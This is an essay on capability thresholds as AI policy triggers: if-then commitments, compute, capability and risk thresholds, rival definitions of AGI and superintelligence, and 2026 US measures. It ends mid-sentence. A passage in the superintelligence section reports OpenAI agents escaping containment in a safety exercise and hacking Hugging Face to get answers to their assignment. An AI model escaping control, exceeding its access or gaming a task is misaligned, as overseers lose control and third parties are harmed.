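# Capability thresholds for transformative AI, and why "AGI" and "superintelligence" make poor policy triggers

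## What a policy trigger is and what it needs

A policy trigger is a condition in a law, contract or policy that, when met, brings a stated duty, right or restriction into force. A growing number of them concern artificial intelligence. The precautions proposed for the most capable systems are expensive and would be wasted on weaker ones, so lawmakers and companies apply them only once a system reaches a certain level of ability. They describe that level in very different ways. Some use broad names such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Others name a single ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or a quantity, such as the amount of computation used in training. A description that is good enough for a forecast or a speech can work badly as a trigger, because someone has to rule on whether it has been met.

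### The parts of a trigger

Triggers in AI policy usually take the form of if-then commitments. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on the major AI companies to state publicly which safety measures they would take if particular "red-line" abilities appeared in their systems. These commitments would serve until regulation was ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave the general formula in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment think tank: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer holds back deployment or further development until they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

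A working rule must specify four things: the condition, the consequence, what evidence will show that the condition holds, and who decides. The formula supplies only the first two.

In Karnofsky's worked example, the condition is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In footnotes, he suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model meets this condition, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. A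 developer that cannot meet these terms should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Evidence is harder to get. The decisive experiment would give one group of determined non-experts the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then see who managed to build a weapon. Nobody can run that, so testers use approximations. They can set participants laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They can have a human expert stand in for the model over chat, note where the advice helped most, and turn the transcripts into questions for automated tests. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote. A quiz is easy to run, and a model that does badly is probably a long way from the threshold, but a good score doesn't show whether a model is close to it.

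Voluntary policies mostly let the company decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. Sometimes the company also reports to its board and says it intends to bring in outside auditors. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, still listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open questions.

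### A measurable stand-in: the drink-drive limit

People fear that drunk drivers will drive unsafely, and British law makes it an offence to drive when drink has impaired one's ability to drive properly. Because impairment is a matter of judgment, it is also an offence to drive with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the body, and this requires no proof that the person drove badly. In England and Wales the limit is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, or 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath.

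The drink-driving limit has all four parts of a trigger. The condition is a concentration of alcohol. The evidence is normally the lower reading from two breath samples, taken with a type of machine that a minister has approved. The police take the samples and a court convicts. The driver has no say in the reading and commits a separate offence by refusing, without a reasonable excuse, to give a sample. The consequence is a conviction and its penalties.

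The limit is a rough measure of danger. The Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalities for motoring offences* (2026), a British government consultation, gives the risk of dying in a crash compared with a driver who has drunk nothing. The risk is at least three times as high between 20 and 50 milligrams, at least six times as high between 50 and 80, and eleven times as high between 80 and 100. Young drivers are at particular risk at any reading. Because risk rises across the whole range rather than starting at 80, legislators had to choose where to set the limit, and they can change it. Scotland lowered its limit to 50 in 2014, and Northern Ireland plans to do the same, with a limit of 20 for novice and professional drivers. The Department for Transport also reports that Scotland saw no significant fall in casualties after the change, and that an academic study found a lower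 limit needs stronger enforcement.

The drink-driving limit is still useful because breath alcohol is quick to measure, rises with the risk of a crash, and can be detected before one happens. A policy trigger for AI needs a similar proxy for danger, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring one and no long record of AI accidents to calibrate such an instrument against.

### Why effects come too late

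Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, credits this definition to Karnofsky. AGI commonly means AI that matches or exceeds humans at the great majority of mental tasks, according to METR's *AGI*, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental tasks.

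Transformative AI is the only one of these terms defined purely by effects, which makes it useless for prevention. Nobody could have identified the industrial revolution on the day a particular steam engine went on sale. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system's properties are only weakly linked to its impact, because so much depends on the environment in which people use it. The impact is therefore still undetermined on the day of release. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), in its notice of the essay, emphasizes that meaningful effects come from the long spread of AI and not from sudden breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point to AGI as well, since people care about AGI for its presumed effects, and conclude that a system can be meaningfully called AGI only in retrospect. That conclusion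 follows directly for transformative AI, but for AGI it depends on the definition, because some definitions describe only what the system can do.

An effect can still serve as a condition when the response is meant to follow it. For example, a government could tie extra unemployment support to a measured fall in employment. The Carnegie Endowment primer similarly concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes, while harms that build up from many lesser incidents may call for watching and reacting.

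### Compute, capability and risk

Rules that have to take effect earlier are based on training compute, capabilities or risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat training compute, the computation used to make a model, as a rough proxy for the model's capabilities, and capabilities as a rough proxy for risk. From compute to risk, the quantities get harder to measure but closer to what people care about.

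| Threshold | What it measures | When a figure is available | How closely it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training starts, from the developer's plans | Loosely, at two removes |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Once there is a model to test | Better, but without users or defences |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | In principle before release, though estimates are unreliable | Directly, if the estimate is right |

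The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold, classing general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can forecast that figure early, and outsiders can understand it. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, algorithmic progress lets developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute than before, so a fixed line can miss small risky models while overloading evaluators with large harmless ones. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. British police use the preliminary breath test similarly, to justify taking the samples that count in court.

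A capability threshold is an ability that makes extra safety measures necessary once a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says such thresholds are observable and measurable to some extent, but that a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment. The factors it omits can be decisive. For example, the danger from a model that gives expert advice on pathogens also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are, and whether they can buy the materials. Karnofsky notes that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might make it infeasible to build a weapon, even with expert help.

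Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, one might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries use similar thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Unlike aviation, AI has little accident data and few well-understood failure modes.

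Even with better data, somebody would have to choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million down to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Choosing the baseline for measuring added risk is also difficult. If each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, the risk it adds looks small, and all of them can use this reasoning to justify behaving recklessly.

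They propose using risk limits indirectly. Regulators or companies first set a limit on risk. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and companies rely mainly on it for their decisions. Because the risk estimates are so uncertain, the risk limit should inform the choice of threshold, not dictate it. This seems the most sensible available way to combine the two. The Forum also calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, and found them to be the most common type in company frameworks. It describes a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold, which involves listing intolerable outcomes and then assessing whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one.

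### Five tests

The five tests below are a working list for judging triggers and are not based on any official standard. They have a partial precedent in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), where Karnofsky wanted each "tripwire" to have a plausible threat model, very high potential for damage and a description precise enough to guide testing. Karnofsky set aside enforcement and accountability, which the last two tests cover.

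1. Evidence can settle whether the condition holds. Otherwise the parties will argue about words on the day they ought to act, and whoever stands to lose by acting will prefer the narrow reading. Karnofsky found this weakness in company policies of the time, with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" that left testers to guess at the level. The proposed remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest test of an ability that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability. But no practical test could then show it, so the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the ability is there.

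2. The trigger fires before the harm. Good protection takes time to build: when Karnofsky wrote, nobody could make models refuse harmful requests reliably, and strong security for weights needed long preparation. Some steps are also irreversible, since anyone who holds a model's published weights can strip out its safeguards. Commitments can allow for this with a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the ability is near. The breath test errs the other way and counts the lower reading, which makes sense where the cost of a mistake is a wrongful conviction.

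3. The trigger tracks the harm. A loose one wastes effort on harmless systems and loses support, and it may still miss the dangerous ones. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, after allowing for society's response. Large-scale fraud might fall short on that account, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause great harm and neglect how likely this is, which can make thresholds too strict.

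4. Someone without a stake decides. Delay costs a developer money, and the uncertainty in risk estimates gives a company room to produce the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate parties to set risk limits, and suggest that outside assessors might each estimate a single step on the path to harm. Independence has a practical cost. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points, so an independent judge would need access to both.

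5. The trigger resists gaming and allows revision. Half-hearted testing can hide an ability that better prompting or more tools would bring out, and a model that has memorised similar tasks can appear to have an ability that it lacks. A line drawn in compute gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Any measure will need repair, then, and the Carnegie Endowment primer warned that many current tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Yet a company that may rewrite its own threshold as its models approach it has not committed itself to much. Revision needs a procedure and an owner other than the party under the duty, in the way that ministers, and not drivers, can change the drink-drive limit.

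The tests conflict with one another. Training compute does very well on the first two and poorly on the third, while a risk estimate does roughly the reverse. A wide buffer gives more time but also catches more harmless models. Easy revision keeps a rule current but gives lobbyists more chances to weaken it.

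## Competing definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI fall into four main groups, according to what they measure: likeness to the human brain, economic work, breadth of mental abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. All of them exclude a pocket calculator, and nearly all would include a machine that could do and learn everything a person can. They differ on whether to include systems that are far better than people at some things and worse at others, as every AI system so far has been.

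### Brains and jobs

Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR quotes him as defining it as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

Gubrud's wording excludes a program that can do all the work of a brain but is much simpler, because it requires a system to match the brain's complexity as well as what brains achieve. Joscha Bach, an early champion of AGI, takes nearly the opposite view. In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him as saying that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less. The complexity requirement also could not settle a dispute,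 because there is no agreed unit for comparing the complexity of a brain with that of an artificial network.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI without reference to the brain, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mattered commercially because AGI was also a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. An AI that outperformed people at all desk work but no manual work might meet the definition in a rich country and not in a poor one. The standard can also shift as machines take over work, because a job that machines do cheaply is worth less, and the work still left to people then makes up more of the total value. METR's definition avoids some of these problems. It covers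 only non-physical work, but requires expert-level automation of the vast majority of it, including complex projects that last for months.

A system trained in advance for thousands of jobs might outperform people at most paid work but be unable to remember what it did yesterday. It would be AGI under the charter's definition but not under one based on mental abilities. Conversely, a system with all the abilities of an ordinary educated adult would meet the second definition but might not meet the charter's, because it would lack the expertise of a surgeon or tax lawyer and might outperform people at very little paid work.

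Other economic definitions measure money instead of work. METR mentions two, based on profits of $100 billion and world economic growth of 10 percent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. These definitions also share a drawback with transformative AI, since the economic effect may come long after the system that causes it. Financial markets might give an earlier signal. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' argument that explosive growth, if it were coming, should show up in real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. But interest rates would reflect investors' beliefs rather than a system's capabilities.

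### Breadth of mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of their skills. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits their paper with replacing the vague "wide range" of tasks with a specific list.

The list comes from research on human intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together, to identify the distinct abilities behind the scores. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

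One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and built ten domains from the rest. They split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving old information.

Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who takes a can of mouldy crisps to the till is likely to know about the mould. To earn the adaptation point, a model must infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from simple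 feedback on its choices.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing and proofreading text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines will not solve | 0 | 7 |
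| Working memory | Holding and reworking text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation or a grocery list from an earlier day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and facts fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
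| Speed | Reading, calculating, reacting and pointing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes GPT-5's gains mainly to improvements in images, sound and mathematics, and to a larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Khoja also helped write the definition. GPT-5 still lost points on vision, scoring 70.8 percent on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark against a human average of 88.9. It also invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz taken without internet access. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because their weights stay frozen after training. Khoja and Hiscott thought closing this gap would need a breakthrough, while ordinary engineering would probably close the others.

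Developers can work around such gaps by putting an entire project in the context window, so the model doesn't have to remember it, or by connecting the model to a search engine, so it doesn't have to recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context, and that search can't replace memory of one's own experience. Their argument may be right as an account of the mind, but it is less helpful for a policy trigger, because a model that finds a dangerous fact by searching can do as much harm as one that remembers it.

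The psychometric method has two advantages over the charter. It specifies which humans the AI has to match, and it builds on tests long used on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates it highly on both counts. The paper also points out that the underlying theory is independent of AI, while the adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark are recent choices that their makers should disclose.

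Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 percent and still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to solve this problem with adding up scores. The examples are all in English. Graders mark the tasks by hand and may choose the best tests available, so two graders can reach different totals. The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests, because a score of 100 percent describes someone who has mastered all the domains, which many people with degrees have not done.

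The published scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project site, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used figures from the original paper that November. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

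### Efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can train a system to be skilled at almost any fixed task if they have enough data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

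A bright child might satisfy this definition, since it concerns the ability to learn rather than existing knowledge. The same child would fail the other tests, having neither a job nor an adult's education. The system already trained for thousands of jobs could satisfy the charter's definition but fail this one if every new job required another huge round of training.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how efficiently people learn the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

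Counting actions is only one way to measure efficiency. Bach would also count the resources a system uses beforehand, and objects to machines that have to train on the whole internet and use vast computing power on simple questions. Efficiency can also be measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while a single run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the benchmark cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. A model can therefore need fewer actions than people and still be much less efficient by other measures.

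### One model under every definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is looser than the charter's definition and does not mention work. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at a press briefing.

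Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The paper found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. It then compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades.

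The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by the machine's design. For both tests, AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, would require connecting Astra to a robot. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do, which is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. AGI Society also included frameworks such as Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which grades breadth and performance separately. It concluded that Astra's results were evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that nobody had directly tested the model on others.

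The comparison also includes a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They would take success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, argues that several look more like superintelligence. It also accuses Marcus of changing his standard, because he helped write the ten-domain definition and then turned to the ten tasks when Huang made the announcement. The task list is older than the definition, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra. But few people could do eight of the ten tasks, so the list is an odd test of human-level ability.

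The evidence that AGI Society assembled for Astra does not include a run of all ten tasks. There is some relevant evidence for one task, converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI says it used Astra to formalise and verify a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, a different, more capable internal model had produced the proof, which was still under independent scrutiny when AGI Society wrote. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. Anyone who applies a definition of AGI therefore has to decide what counts as the system.

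| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the brain (Gubrud) | Cannot be settled | Nobody has an agreed way to compare complexity |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | Large gaps on computer tasks, and manual work counts too |
| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI's looser wording) | Yes, according to Brockman | Brockman named no test |
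| Breadth of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | No published score |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not established | Better than the human baseline, but only on one kind of game |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Untested as a set | No run of all ten |
| Generality at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | So did much earlier language models |

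Astra is hard to judge by the charter's definition because its abilities are uneven. AGI Society cites OpenAI's figures of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports a perfect score on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. None of these figures measures the share of paid work that Astra does better than people, since a model can fail a task that most workers would also fail, or pass one that doesn't resemble any job. "Probably not" is therefore a judgment about the remaining gaps and the amount of physical work in the economy, and someone who counted only desk work could reasonably disagree.

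ARC Prize had more direct evidence. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and other support. With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Even so, it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. It had also said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. This is consistent with its definition, which covers "any skill" and is therefore broader than any single benchmark, but it leaves ARC Prize without a test that could confirm AGI.

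Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, has the least demanding definition. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate, so a calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that has learned to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By this definition, those early models were already AGI. One objection is that general ability in people does not come from language, since people can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models. Either way, a policy trigger based on this definition would have fired years ago, on systems too weak to justify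 expensive precautions.

The disagreement over Astra is about what counts as AGI, not about what Astra can do. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing Goertzel could not do alone, but did it faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Musser counts him among the researchers who think today's systems fall short, but an employer applying OpenAI's charter could treat the extra speed as outperforming a human. More testing could fill in the untested rows of the table, but the results would not show a court or regulator which row a law meant by "AGI".

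OpenAI could restrict the model without answering that question. It said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and both versions it announced block access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

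## Superintelligence in theory and in law

Theorists disagree less about what "superintelligence" means than about what "AGI" means. They use the first term for a machine far better than people at almost every mental task. Lawmakers and officials have used it less consistently. In September 2026, two members of Congress and a British MP proposed banning superintelligence, while President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all kinds of AI "superintelligence".

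### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in a 1965 essay. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

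An intelligence explosion could begin before any machine meets Good's definition. A machine that designed computers and algorithms better than anyone alive could set it off even if it wrote mediocre novels and so did not surpass people at all intellectual activities. Anyone who worries mainly about the explosion should therefore watch for skill at AI research rather than wait for a machine that surpasses people at everything.

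In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom describes three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a digital copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

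An examiner could easily miss any of the three kinds of superintelligence. A test that scores answers but not speed would rate a speed superintelligence as human-level. Testing one copy of a model would reveal little about the danger from many copies working together. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), for example, describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. To detect a quality superintelligence, examiners would need problems that no human can solve but whose solutions humans can check. Such problems are common in mathematics but rare in diplomacy.

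### How far above people?

Neither Good nor Bostrom put a number on "far" or "greatly". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, come closer. They start from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own way of awarding points. V(π, μ) is the agent π's expected reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support an argument rather than to grade real systems. They argue that intelligence is a continuum with a theoretical maximum, and that their purposes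 therefore don't require an exact boundary for either AGI or superintelligence.

One pair of definitions places AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The definition of superintelligence excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies running in parallel, and the comparison is with groups partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives.

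Defining superintelligence relative to humans is also difficult because humans improve. People with textbooks, computers and better methods can do things their grandparents could not, so the level a machine has to beat keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues consider two definitions that deal with this problem.

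The first requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. At that speed, it would have to outdo 20,000 experts' 200,000 person-years of work in a year or less. The 2010 limit keeps the human benchmark fixed and prevents the experts from building a superintelligence of their own.

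Under the second definition, called "human obsolescence", a system is superintelligent when it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. This could be a much higher bar, since people might keep contributing something to very powerful systems for a long time. Genewein and colleagues prefer the first definition and warn that the second invites a misunderstanding, because even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

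For a court, one advantage of the second definition is that it could be tested by experiment. Examiners could give the same problems to the system alone and to the system working with a team of experts, then compare the results. In chess, strong players working with a program could once beat the program alone, but now they add little. The comparison can mislead, though. People also add nothing to a calculator doing long division, so the problems would have to be hard and varied. A team that worked badly with the system would also make it look more superintelligent than it was. The first definition can't be tested this way, because nobody can send 20,000 experts back to 2010. A judge could only estimate what they would have achieved.

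A statute that compares AI with "humans" also has a moving baseline, because the result depends on which tools the humans may use. If they may use the latest AI, a machine can hardly ever exceed them, since they can hand it the task, but if they may use nothing, a pocket calculator exceeds them at arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues fixed the year and the tools for this reason, but the American bills that define superintelligence specify neither.

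### The renaming order

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The change does not affect existing rules, contracts or grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his Truth Social followers, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". He posted the order with a document bearing the signatures of six technology executives, including Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who had both suggested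 earlier that month that AGI had arrived.

The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" but keeps the federal definition of AI in section 9401 of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter (2024). That section covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. It does not require any particular level of ability, so spam filters and programs that recommend films count as Super Intelligence.

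The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was 28 November, and as of 5 December no draft appeared to be public. Replacing the definition could have wider effects than the renaming has had, because other documents use the statutory definition. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gives AI "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". If Congress rewrote that paragraph to describe only very powerful systems, rules that rely on it could stop covering ordinary systems.

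*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer on the news site Defense One, noted that the new name was already a term of art. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the day after the signing with his own order. The press release *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the order permanently declares that artificial intelligence is to be called "Artificial Intelligence" in California. Newsom added that super intelligence was "clearly not coming from the White House". The order was partly a joke, and the release describes it as "declaring the obvious". But companies dealing with both governments now face two official names for one technology.

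Federal use of the new name has since spread. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported in October that the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Someone who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" could easily mistake it for a group preparing for machines beyond human control.

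The two-word spelling does not prevent confusion, because it sounds the same as the one-word spelling, and reporters quoting Trump have already written the name as one word. Suppose a new federal contract imposed a duty on the contractor once it had developed "super intelligence", without defining the term. If the term were read according to the order, the duty would bind any firm with a spam filter from the first day, whereas the same words in a contract signed a year earlier might never have bound anyone. Drafters can avoid this by defining the term in the text, as the sponsors of the American bills did.

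### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

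Penalties like these require a clear definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two parts, and a system that meets either one is superintelligent.

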